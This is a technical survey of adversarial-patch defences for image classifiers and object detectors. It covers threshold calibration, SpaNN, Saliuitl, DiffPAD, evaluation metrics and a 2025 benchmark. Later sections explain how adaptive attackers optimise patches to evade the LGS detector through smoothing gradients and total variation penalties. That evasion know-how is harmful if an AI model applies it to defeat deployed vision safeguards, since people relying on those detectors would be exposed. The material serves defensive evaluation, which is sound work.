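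5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on copies of the images shrunk two and four times by block averaging.
6. Run the finished detector on new clean images and count the alarms.

The number of images limits the precision of step 4. If 10 of 1,000 independent images exceed the threshold, the long-run alarm rate probably lies between 0.55% and 1.8%. If 100 of 10,000 do, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from one recording provide far less information than 1,000 separate scenes. For the same reason, frames from one recording should not appear in both the calibration set and the final check.

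An overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate in one group of images. If foliage makes up a tenth of the images and causes all the false alarms, an overall rate of 1% means that 10% of the foliage images raise one. Each group can have its own threshold if the detector can identify an image's group when it runs. It can read the resolution from the file, but it may not be able to identify the type of scene. In that case, using the highest threshold of any group limits false alarms in every group but makes the detector less sensitive in the others.

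Testing several scales helps detect patches close to the camera. Suppose a patch's cells are four pixels wide and neighbouring cells differ by 60 levels on average. The mean difference between neighbouring pixels is then 15. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels raises it to 60 if the blocks line up with the cells, but only to about 21 if they are half a cell off. Testing several scales doesn't help with patches far from the camera, because their cells have already merged in the sensor and enlarging the image does not separate them.

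Checking an image at more scales adds false alarms. Three scales that each flag 1% of clean images could together flag up to 3%. To keep the overall rate at the desired level, a detector can divide each scale's score by that scale's threshold, take the largest ratio, and compare it with a single cutoff calibrated on clean images.

Clean images alone aren't enough to measure how many patches the threshold misses. The builder also has to add patches at several cell widths before the camera's blur and compression, or simulate those steps afterwards, because a sharp patch pasted into a finished JPEG is rougher than a photographed patch would be.

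### SpaNN and Saliuitl

Calibration still produces one threshold, and an attacker may be able to stay just below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) instead examines how an image responds to many thresholds. Its detector needs access to the protected model because it uses the model's feature map, the outputs of one of its first layers.

Researchers tested how much the choice of threshold matters using 3,334 ImageNet photographs and versions of them with one, two and four patches. For each image, they counted how many neurons exceeded a given share of the strongest activation and how many regions exceeded a given share of the highest entropy. The counts for clean and attacked images were clearly different at some thresholds but overlapped at others. When the counts were plotted across all thresholds, the curves for clean and attacked images had different shapes, regardless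 of the number of patches.

SpaNN turns this observation into a detector:

1. Add up the channels of the feature map to obtain one value per position.
2. Apply 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the map's maximum in steps of 5%. At each one, mark the positions that reach it.
3. Group neighbouring marked positions into clusters with DBSCAN, a standard method for finding dense groups of points.
4. Record four numbers per threshold: the marked positions, the clusters, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.
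5. Pass the resulting 80 numbers to a small neural network, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

A patch tends to activate a compact area strongly, so its cluster may persist at thresholds where natural features have broken up. The network learns from examples how clusters change with the threshold. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset, using clean images and images with one patch.

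The next table gives the share of images that SpaNN correctly classified as clean or attacked. Each attacked image contained one patch. For the person and object detection sets (INRIA and Pascal VOC), the network was trained on the same type of attack.

| Images | 4 thresholds | 10 thresholds | 20 thresholds | 50 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 94.97% | 95.83% | 97.57% | 96.53% |
| Pascal VOC | 87.99% | 91.37% | 95.67% | 92.66% |
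| ImageNet | 93.39% | 95.84% | 96.62% | 96.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.15% | 98.57% | 98.63% | 98.86% |

More thresholds helped up to a point, but the computing time grew almost in proportion to their number. Byrd Victorica and colleagues consider 10 thresholds a good compromise. They suspect that overfitting caused the drop at 50 thresholds on the two object detection sets, meaning that the network learned accidental details of its training images.

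SpaNN with 20 thresholds was less accurate against a natural-looking patch absent from training, reaching 90.15% on INRIA and 86.13% on Pascal VOC when the attack succeeded. Under the same conditions, Jedi, the entropy defence, reached 68.94% and 65.15%. These accuracies are calculated over clean and attacked images together, so guessing would give about 50%.

The advantage of many thresholds was clearest with several patches. On successful ImageNet attacks with one patch, Themis, a detector with two fixed thresholds on the feature map, did slightly better than SpaNN (97.66% against 96.66%). With four patches, Themis fell to 57.79% while SpaNN reached 97.33%. The fixed thresholds do not explain the whole gap, because Themis also assumes there is only one patch.

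SpaNN can also train without examples of attacks, by learning to tell the 80 numbers computed for a clean image apart from random numbers. With 20 thresholds and one patch, this version's accuracy was 96.18% on INRIA and 93.78% on ImageNet, but only 84.17% on Pascal VOC. On the natural-looking patch, its accuracy on Pascal VOC was 71.74%.

A difference map could replace the feature map in this procedure. The detector would mark pixels above a series of gradient thresholds and record how the clusters change, without using the protected model. This variant would need its own tests, because a patch may form a compact cluster in the model's features but not in the pixel differences. If the thresholds were fractions of the maximum gradient, one extreme pixel would shift all of them, a weakness shared with min-max normalisation.

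*Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses the same kind of detector and adds a repair stage. The repair runs only if the detection score reaches a final threshold. It starts with the most active positions, fills the corresponding pixels with colours from their surroundings and runs the model again. Then it lowers the activation threshold and repairs a larger area. It stops when the positions to repair would cover at least half the image or, for a classifier, when the label changes.

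On ImageNet with one patch, Saliuitl restored the original label in 88.69% of successful attacks and spoiled the label of 0.71% of clean images. PAD restored almost as many (88.38%) but spoiled 20.73%. Saliuitl did worse on triangular patches, restoring 50.65% of the labels and spoiling 6.12%.

Even with many activation thresholds instead of one, the final decision still depends on a single number. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried 100 values for it and reported the best result for each type of attack. They also tuned the competing defences, which makes the comparison fairer. But a defender has to set the threshold before knowing which attack will occur, so the results could be worse in practice.

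### DiffPAD

*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts its threshold to the estimated size of the patch. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, then restores it with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The network fills in plausible detail but cannot recover the exact pattern of a noisy patch. The difference between the restored and original images is therefore largest at the patch, much like the residual of a denoising filter.

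The threshold for this difference is

$$\tau = 0.066\,E + 14.90$$

where $E$ is the mean squared error between the restored image and the original. A larger patch raises $E$ and with it the threshold. DiffPAD counts the pixels above $\tau$ and takes their number as the patch's area. It then slides a square of that area across a second map, which marks all differences above a fixed value of 9, and chooses the position with the most marked pixels. Finally, the diffusion model fills in the chosen square.

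Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the restoration error that grows in proportion to the patch's area, which gives some mathematical support for a link between error and patch size. Because the error itself may not grow this way, they also tested the link. They used two attacks on two classifiers to make patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, and searched for the threshold that gave the best estimate of each patch's area. The best thresholds rose roughly linearly with the error.

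The method located the patch accurately at all three sizes, with an average IoU between the chosen square and the true patch of 80.42% to 86.69%. However, it assumes that there is only one patch and that it fits in a square. It is also slower than Jedi, taking 2.45 seconds per image of 256 by 256 pixels compared with 0.32 seconds.

The formula may also need new values at other scales. A patch close to the camera has coarse cells that can remain after the fourfold reduction, so it should cause a smaller error than a fine patch of the same area. But a clean photograph with a lot of fine texture can have a large error. DiffPAD treats an image as clean if its error is below 62, but Fu and colleagues show clean pictures in which it still found small patches. The repairs were barely visible, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 2 percentage points on both classifiers. They do not report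 how many clean images exceeded the cut-off.

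## Measuring detections and false alarms

A test of a patch defence can check four things: whether the defence flagged the image, whether it found the right region, whether the protected model recovered, and how the defence affected clean images. Each needs its own measure, because a defence can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four questions and their measures

| Question | Measure | Calculation |
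|---|---|---|
| Did the defence flag the attacked image? | True-positive rate | Flagged attacked images ÷ all attacked images |
| Did it find the right region? | Intersection over union (IoU) | Area shared by flagged region and patch ÷ total area the two cover |
| Did the model recover? | Recovered accuracy, or average precision for an object detector | Correctness on attacked images after the repair |
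| What happened to clean images? | False-positive rate | Flagged clean images ÷ all clean images |
| | Clean accuracy | Correctness on clean images with the defence running, compared with no defence |

The true- and false-positive rates require one decision per image. A difference detector can use its highest window score, but some defences only return a repaired picture. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on finding patches in tampered training images, adapted such methods to give one score per image. Its test set contained every picture with and without a patch, so no method could score well just because the attacked and clean images showed different scenes.

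IoU penalises both regions that are too large and regions that are too small, although the two errors have different effects. Suppose the patch is 42 by 42 pixels. A detector that flags a surrounding square of 90 by 90 pixels covers the whole patch, but its IoU is only 22%. A detector that flags a square of 30 by 30 pixels inside the patch has an IoU of 51%, which passes the common 50% criterion, but almost half the patch stays in the image.

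There are also two ways to average IoU over many images, and Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, use both:

$$\text{SmIoU} = \frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n)}, \qquad \text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{TP_n}{TP_n + FP_n + FN_n}$$

For image $n$, $TP_n$ is the number of patch pixels the defence flagged, $FP_n$ is the number of background pixels it flagged, and $FN_n$ is the number of patch pixels it missed. If a defence flags exactly the pixels of a 100 by 100 patch in one image and flags nothing in another image with a 20 by 20 patch, SmIoU is 96% and NmIoU is 50%. Neither measure is useful for clean images, because a correct result gives 0 divided by 0.

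### Good on one measure, bad on another

Some detectors miss patches that fail to fool the model. In their tests of SpaNN, Byrd Victorica and colleagues call an attack on a classifier effective if the classifier mislabels the attacked image, and they report results for effective and ineffective attacks separately. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each of four detectors correctly classified as clean or attacked, with one patch per attacked image.

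| Detector | Effective attacks | Ineffective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.66% | 96.35% |
| Themis | 97.66% | 59.20% |
| Jedi | 89.07% | 49.81% |
| NAPGuard | 69.82% | 69.00% |

Byrd Victorica and colleagues turned Jedi into a detector by raising an alarm whenever its repair changed the model's output. This detector usually misses patches that fail to change the label, because removing them rarely changes the label either. Themis has the same weakness. A test of pixel differences should avoid this weakness because it does not use the model's output. Detecting failed attacks can be valuable because it warns the defender that someone is trying to fool the model.

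Accuracy on clean images can stay almost unchanged even when a defence raises false alarms. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) compares the output of an ordinary object detector with a more robust map of where objects are, and raises an alarm if the map contains an object that the detector missed. An alarm replaces the whole output, so all objects in a wrongly flagged image count as missed. On the Pascal VOC photographs with the detector YOLOv4, average precision on clean images fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%, but 4.0% of clean images raised an alarm at the setting where YOLOv4 finds 80% of the objects. Average precision, by contrast, covers all settings. At 30 video frames per second, a 4.0% rate would mean more than one false alarm per second.

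### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most images that a deployed detector examines are clean. Suppose 1 image in 10,000 contains a patch and the detector catches 95% of patches. Among 10,000 images it then raises 0.95 true alarms on average. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the 9,999 clean images add about 500 false ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are true:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot TPR}{\pi \cdot TPR + (1-\pi) \cdot FPR}$$

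Here $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of images with a patch, and $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true- and false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 images | True alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.95 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.95 | 0.94% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 0.95 | 24% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.95 | 49% |

Catching every patch would raise the precision in the top row only from 0.19% to 0.20%. A detector that caught half the patches but had a false-positive rate of 0.03% would reach 14% precision. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument for systems that detect computer break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits their performance.

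Tests with equal numbers of clean and attacked images overstate a detector's precision when attacks are rare in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a false-positive rate of 2% on clean images, then reports precision on a balanced set. A detector with that false-positive rate that catches 95% of attacks has a precision of 98% on a balanced set, but 0.5% if 1 image in 10,000 is patched. ROC-AUC does not reflect this drop because it does not depend on how common attacks are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) therefore recommends precision and recall for rare attacks, and ROC curves only up to a false-positive rate that users could handle.

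Accuracy alone is not very informative when patches are rare. If one image in 10,000 has a patch, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026), the accuracy of the best detectors fell from about 99% on patches they had seen in training to between 77% and 80% on new ones. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate. If its test sets had equal numbers of patched and clean images, 80% accuracy would be compatible with any false-positive rate from 0% to 40%.

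The true base rate is usually unknown, so it makes sense to report precision at several possible rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) advises. With a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.03%, precision is 76% if 1 image in 1,000 is patched and 0.3% if 1 in a million is patched.

If a detector raises no alarm on $n$ independent clean images, one can be 95% confident that its long-run false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is as low as 0.03% therefore takes about 10,000 clean images with no false alarms. The INRIA test set has 288 images, so even no false alarms there would only show that the rate is probably below about 1%.

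### What the clean test set should contain

The false-positive rate also depends on which clean images are in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for detectors of attacks on AI programs that use software tools. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harmless cases that resembled attacks. When attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

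For a test based on pixel differences, the difficult cases are clean images with dense, abrupt detail:

- **Foliage.** Small leaves alternate between light and shadow and can flag many neighbouring windows.
- **Fences.** A fence with edges every seven pixels puts at least two in every LGS window, which is enough to flag it if they are among the steepest in the image.
- **Printed text.** Black letters on white paper have nearly the largest possible differences, and small print packs many strokes into a window.
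- **Fabric.** Checks, stripes and coarse weaves resemble patches and appear where attackers put patches against person detectors. A fine weave can also produce false stripes, known as moiré, when it interferes with the camera's pixel grid.
- **Screens.** A photographed display can show moiré as well as sharp text, and it has a closed rectangular border.
- **Noisy night scenes.** Sensor noise can flag blank surfaces across the whole image.

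No published test of a patch detector appears to give false-positive rates for each of these groups. The closest evidence is a single failure in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which describes a defence that inserts a known object into the picture and raises an alarm if the model cannot recognise it. In a clean photograph, a complex background kept the model from recognising the inserted object and caused a false alarm.

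A builder who knows the false-alarm rate for each kind of image can estimate the overall rate at a new location. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of foliage images and 0.01% of all others. If 1% of the images show foliage, the overall rate is 0.03%, or 3 false alarms per 10,000 images. In a park where 20% of the images show foliage, the same detector's rate rises to 0.41%, or 41 false alarms per 10,000 images.

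Clean and attacked test images should receive the same noise and compression. Kumar and Agarwal added noise to both classes, so a detector could not succeed by treating noise as a sign of attack. Stickers and squares of random noise that don't fool the model are also worth including. A difference detector will probably flag the noise squares, so the builder has to decide beforehand whether to count that as an error.

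### What an alarm should trigger

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what they cost. Let $H$ be the harm that a correct alarm prevents and $C$ the cost of a false one. The detector does more good than harm if

$$FPR < \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot TPR \cdot \frac{H}{C}$$

Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is patched and the detector catches 95% of patched images. If a missed attack is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, the detector does more good than harm only if its false alarm rate is below 0.095%. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful, the limit is 9.5%.

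Masking covers the flagged region and lets the model continue. A false alarm often does little harm, so a false-positive rate of several per cent may be acceptable. Clean accuracy should be measured after masking, especially on images in which the mask covers an object that matters. Deciding separately whether to repair the image at all reduces the damage, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues credit this step with preserving Saliuitl's performance on clean images.

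**Rejection** discards the model's output, so each false alarm leaves the system without an answer. An attacker can also cause rejections by displaying any noisy picture, even one that would not fool the model. A system that rejects images needs a much lower false-positive rate than one that masks them, as well as a safe way to continue without the camera.

**Human review** is limited by the reviewers' time. At a million images a day and the base rate above, a false-positive rate of 0.03% gives about 300 false and 95 true alarms. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes a little over three hours. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the 50,000 false alarms would take more than 400 hours. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers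 expected, and warns that such alerts can hide the real ones. The University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture points out that people may eventually ignore such a system or switch it off.

Checking fewer images also reduces the number of false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are more common and a false alarm is easier to justify. For example, an entrance camera could run the detector only when someone requests access.

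### The 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on pedestrian detection under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 photographs of 416 by 416 pixels from INRIA and COCO. Most patches were for hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a person, and the attacker had full access to the object detector. They reported average precision for people, attack success, IoU and computing time.

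The table gives average precision for the nine defences without a formal guarantee. The lowest value is the worst result across all combinations of attack and object detector. The clean values come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | How it finds patches | Hiding attacks, mean | Hiding attacks, lowest | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
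| None | – | 30.74% | – | 92.70% |
| NutNet | Poor reconstruction by a network trained on clean images | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| PAD | Mutual information and compression | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | Object detector trained on patches | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
| LGS | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| Adyolo | Object detector with an added patch class | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% |
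| SAC | Segmentation network trained on patches | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
| Jedi | Entropy | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the model | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |

LGS came fourth under attack, ahead of several trained defences, but it lowered average precision on clean images by 6 points. Only DIFFender lowered it more. Zheng and colleagues explain that LGS tends to mistake background for a patch. They also replaced its darkening step with a filled mask, because the attackers had optimised most patches to be smooth and the original repair was too weak. The result therefore tests LGS's flagging better than it tests the complete 2018 defence.

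The apparent gain of 41 points for LGS is probably too high, because the undefended average precision of 30.74% looks more like an average of worst cases than an overall mean. In a separate table, average precision without a defence was between 34% and 73% for five of the attacks, with a mean of 52%. These five attacks seem representative, since each of the six defences in that table has a mean over them within 4 points of its overall mean. LGS gained about 20 points over the undefended mean of 52%. Its lowest scores on the 11 object detectors average 51%, which is also about 20 points above 30.74%.

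LGS took about 0.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.07 for NutNet and more than 30 for PAD. That is slow for such simple arithmetic and may reflect the implementation. LGS also worked against appearing attacks, where a patch makes the detector report a person who isn't there. It reduced the average precision of these false detections on YOLOv2 from 35.43% to 3.13%. Against a hiding attack called T-SEA on YOLOv3, LGS scored 78.37% with one patch, 74.81% with two and 72.63% with three. The two defences with formal guarantees, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, reached about 69% with one patch, but their guarantees cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

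The benchmark confirms that locating a patch accurately is different from restoring the model's output. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, with only average localisation, left the fewest successful attacks. Against T-SEA, PAD had an SmIoU of 24% and NAPGuard 77%, yet their average precision after the defence was much closer, at 73.55% and 79.21%. PAD's masks covered much of the background, which lowers IoU but often leaves the person visible. For larger patches, localisation improved while average precision fell. Zheng and colleagues conclude that average precision is the better way to compare defences. This holds for systems that repair images, but not for a detector that only raises alarms.

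Results on clean images also vary between papers. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduced NutNet, reports a loss of 0.4% on clean images, while the benchmark measured a loss of 3.3 points. *AntiStyler* lists reduced performance on clean images as a common weakness of patch defences.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from different angles. The attacks weakened with distance, and the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch. Defences that worked on digital images generally worked on these photographs too, except that PAD sometimes masked the people themselves. In the benchmark's adaptive tests, attackers could get past LGS fairly easily by making the patch smoother.

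### Do high frequencies explain the hard patches?

Naturalistic patches look like ordinary pictures. Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds, GNAP and DM-NAP, both dog pictures made with generative models, with three less natural kinds of patch and found little difference in high-frequency content. They reject the suggestion in earlier papers that naturalistic patches escape detection because their high frequencies resemble those of their surroundings.

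Zheng and colleagues then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. A low value means the sets are similar. For patches made against one object detector, the three less natural kinds were 61 to 97 from each other and 107 to 137 from the dog pictures. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences fail on patches whose data distribution differs from that of the patches used to develop them. Consistent with this, the one exception among the less natural patches, made with the TC-EGA method against YOLOv2, was far from the others in FID and also evaded NAPGuard and Adyolo.

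The retraining results support the conclusion for learned defences. Training SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on the benchmark's more varied patches raised average precision by a mean of 15.09 points. Against AdvCloak, a patch absent from the training data, SAC improved from 4.17% to 71.29%, but Adyolo improved only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

Naturalistic patches also reduced average precision less than T-SEA did, so defences had less to recover. Without a defence, average precision was 73% under GNAP and 71% under DM-NAP, compared with 37% under T-SEA. If the clean average of 92.70% is the ceiling, PAD recovered 66% of the loss from T-SEA, 50% from GNAP and 62% from DM-NAP. NAPGuard recovered 76%, 40% and 13%. The naturalistic patches were therefore much harder for NAPGuard but only somewhat harder for PAD, which needs no training on patches.

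The conclusion does not directly apply to pixel-difference tests. LGS is not trained on examples, so an unfamiliar data distribution cannot explain its misses. The benchmark's table of results by attack omits LGS, although the supplement plots its precision-recall curves under both kinds of dog picture. Most of the less natural patches were also optimised with a penalty on total variation, which removes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. These patches have similar high-frequency content to the dog pictures, but unpenalised patches such as LaVAN may not.

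## Attackers who optimise against the detector

A test on pixel differences is a fixed formula, so anyone who knows it can compute a patch's score before using the patch. An adaptive attacker can therefore optimise the patch for a low score as well as for fooling the model. The detector may still be useful, because a patch that has to stay smooth may fool the model less often. How useful it is depends on how much the smoothness weakens the attack.

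### The price of a low score

Let $A(\delta)$ measure how well a patch $\delta$ fools the model, and let $S(\delta)$ be its highest window score. An unaware attacker maximises $A$ alone. An adaptive attacker maximises

$$A(\delta) - c\,S(\delta)$$

where the weight $c$ sets how much strength the attacker gives up for a lower score. If the detector raises an alarm above a threshold $t$, the strongest patch that raises no alarm has the strength

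$$A^*(t) = \max_{\delta:\ S(\delta) \le t} A(\delta)$$

Lowering the threshold $t$ leaves the attacker fewer patches to choose from, so $A^*(t)$ falls or stays the same, but the detector then flags more clean images. Tests with attackers who don't know about the detector show how often their patches exceed $t$, but give no information about $A^*(t)$.

An attacker can easily optimise against an average of neighbour differences because the average changes steadily as pixel values change. Only the final comparison with the threshold has no usable gradient, and the attacker can leave it out and lower the score directly.

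The LGS threshold also allows strong contrast. In an image whose steepest gradient is 250 levels, LGS flags a window if its mean gradient exceeds 25 levels. Stripes that brighten steadily from black to white over 11 pixels and darken again over the next 11 have a gradient of only 23 levels, and almost two of them fit in a 42-pixel patch. Random single-pixel noise would far exceed the threshold, so the threshold limits fine detail much more than contrast. Only experiments can show whether a coarse pattern can fool a particular model.

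### The dispute over LGS

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS with BPDA, the substitute-gradient method described earlier. They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images with 42-pixel LaVAN patches, using the same target label, position and number of steps against every defence.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| LGS, $\lambda = 2.3$ | 18% |
| Digital watermarking | 25.6% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 73.3% |
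| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 75% |
| Total variance minimisation | 78.1% |
| Reduced colour depth | 83% |

Naseer and colleagues attributed the result to how few values the attacker can change. An attacker who can change a whole 299 by 299 image controls 268,203 colour values, but a 42 by 42 patch contains only 5,292. LGS then pushes the noisy values in the patch close to zero, so changing them has little effect on the classifier. They acknowledged that protection weakens as the patch grows.

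Chiang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion two years later. They used the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly changes each patch pixel's value by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error. Against LGS, they computed the loss gradient through both the smoothing step and the classifier. Against Hayes's digital watermarking defence, which is based on influential pixels, they used BPDA with the identity function. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack.

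| Defence and attack | 42 pixels | 52 pixels | 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, unaware attacker | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS, gradient through the smoothing | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking, unaware attacker | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking, BPDA | 13% | 8% | 5% |

When the attacker took LGS into account, accuracy fell by a further 64 to 70 percentage points. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, and a real attacker might have more freedom. The 78% in the first row is above the 71.05% that Naseer and colleagues measured for LGS on clean images, so the two groups probably used different selections of images. Comparisons within this table are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two papers.

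### Why the first test was too weak

Naseer and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function, a poor substitute for a defence that changes the attacker's pixels as drastically as LGS does. LGS turns a pixel $x_i$ into $T_i = x_i(1 - \lambda g_i)$, and the normalised gradient $g_i$ depends on the pixel and its neighbours. Inside a flagged window, and where $\lambda g_i$ is below 1, the exact derivative is

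$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial x_j} = (1 - \lambda g_i)\,\mathbf{1}[i=j] - \lambda x_i \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 150, its right neighbour has 110, and the steepest gradient elsewhere in the image is 250. Using only this horizontal difference, $g = 40/250 = 0.16$. With $\lambda = 2.3$, LGS lowers the pixel to $150 \times (1 - 2.3 \times 0.16) = 94.8$. An attacker who replaces LGS with the identity function in the backward pass sets the derivative of this output to 1 with respect to the pixel itself and 0 with respect to its neighbours.

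| Change before LGS | Predicted change in the filtered pixel, identity | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the pixel from 150 to 151 | +1 | −0.76 |
| Raise the neighbour from 110 to 111 | 0 | +1.38 |

Brightening the pixel makes it darker after filtering, because the larger difference triggers more darkening. The identity therefore predicts a change in the wrong direction, and it leaves out the neighbour's influence. An attacker who uses it gets no indication that a smoother patch would survive LGS better.

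In very noisy areas, $\lambda g$ reaches its limit of 1 and LGS turns the pixel black whatever its original value. Small changes to the pixel then have no effect, which fits Naseer and colleagues' explanation that LGS suppresses gradients in the patch. But this only shows that an optimiser can get stuck in one region of possible patches. Smoother patches that fool the classifier may still exist.

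Chiang and colleagues used only the derivative of the smoothing, which was enough to guide the optimiser even though the division into windows and the threshold were not differentiable. An attacker therefore doesn't need an exact derivative of every step, as long as the substitute still leads the optimiser towards smaller differences between neighbouring pixels.

The identity function may not explain the whole disagreement. Chiang and colleagues used the same substitute to break digital watermarking, even though that defence also blacks out pixels. They also used an easier criterion for success, accepting any wrong label, whereas Naseer and colleagues required a particular one. Chiang and colleagues did not include an identity-based attack on LGS in their comparison, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

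Attack experiments also give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which Chiang and colleagues define as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under the worst allowed patch at the worst allowed position. No practical attack can search all patches, so a measured accuracy of 14% means that the true value is 14% or lower on those images. Likewise, an attack success rate of 18% means that the best attack would succeed at least that often. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained classifiers with a certificate, a mathematical lower bound on accuracy that holds against every patch of a given size, but LGS has no such bound.

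### A broken repair and an evaded detector

Both groups checked the classifier's label after the repair, so their results, like the earlier accuracies for LGS, are not detection rates. LGS may still have flagged many of the patches that fooled the classifier.

Naseer and colleagues suggested that detection might work where repair fails. They wrote that an attacker who can change an image without limit can get it past any defence, but that the changes also make the image less like ordinary images and so easier to detect. This argument holds for an attacker who makes ever larger changes without regard for the detector, but it is weaker for one who includes the detector's score in the attack's objective.

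The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues gives better evidence on detection. Smoother patches got past LGS fairly easily in its tests. If the adaptive tests used the benchmark's filled mask, a patch had to keep much of its area unflagged to work. That would suggest that attackers can evade the threshold test as well as the repair.

### Total variation penalties

Many attackers make their patches smoother without having any detector in mind. Printers and cameras blur abrupt changes between single pixels, so a patch that depends on such changes may stop working once printed. Designers of printed patches therefore often minimise

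$$L_{\text{model}}(\delta) + \alpha\,TV(\delta)$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is low when the patch fools the model, $TV$ is the total variation of the patch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any pixel, the two differences and the gradient magnitude satisfy

$$|\nabla I| \le |D_x| + |D_y| \le \sqrt{2}\,|\nabla I|$$

The total variation per pixel is therefore never less than the mean gradient magnitude and never more than 1.41 times as large. A penalty meant to help with printing also lowers nearly the same quantity that LGS compares with its threshold. The patch may still exceed the threshold, because the designer chose $\alpha$ for another purpose and because a penalty on the whole patch can leave one window rough.

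Wang and colleagues tested LGS against three attacks that hide people from object detectors with unnatural-looking patches. Zheng and colleagues found that most such patches are made with a total variation penalty. The attackers did not take LGS into account. The table averages the published results over five object detectors and includes PAD for comparison. The figures are mean average precision, so higher values mean better protection.

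| Attack | No defence | LGS | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 28.2% | 46.2% | 78.9% |
| AdvPatch | 40.7% | 61.1% | 84.9% |
| TC-EGA | 44.9% | 69.9% | 81.6% |

LGS recovered some of the lost precision in each case, but its precision stayed well below PAD's. Wang and colleagues also printed an AdvPatch pattern 28 centimetres wide and filmed people wearing it. Averaged over the same five object detectors, LGS cut the attack's success rate by only about a third, from 26.7% to 17.6% at 1 metre and from 21.3% to 14.9% at 3 metres.

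The weak results may be due more to the repair than to the flags. A pixel with $g = 0.15$ keeps about 66% of its brightness at $\lambda = 2.3$, so a fairly smooth patch remains visible even when LGS flags every window it covers. On the object detector YOLOv3 under T-SEA, LGS reached 40.22% in tests by Wang and colleagues and 78.37% in tests by Zheng and colleagues, who used the filled mask. The two tests used different images and patches, which may also have affected the results, but a gap of 38 percentage points is still a good reason to test the flags separately before rejecting the threshold test.

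### Looking for smoothed patches at a coarser scale

Smoothing a patch moves its contrast from fine detail to wider patterns, which a defender can also measure. The stripes described earlier have a mean neighbour difference of 23 levels at full resolution. If the detector first averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the mean difference between neighbouring blocks is about 70 levels.

Photographs also have larger differences at a coarser scale, but the increase is often smaller. In Barthelmé's photograph, differences between pixels four apart are at most 1.9 times as large as those between direct neighbours, and averaging the blocks cannot make the increase larger than that. The stripes therefore stand out more clearly at the coarser scale in this example.

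An attacker who knows about the second test can add its score to the objective too. Each extra test leaves the attacker fewer patches to choose from, but the defender cannot make all the tests strict. Ordinary objects have strong contrast over distances of 10 or 20 pixels, so a test at that scale needs a threshold high enough to let them pass.

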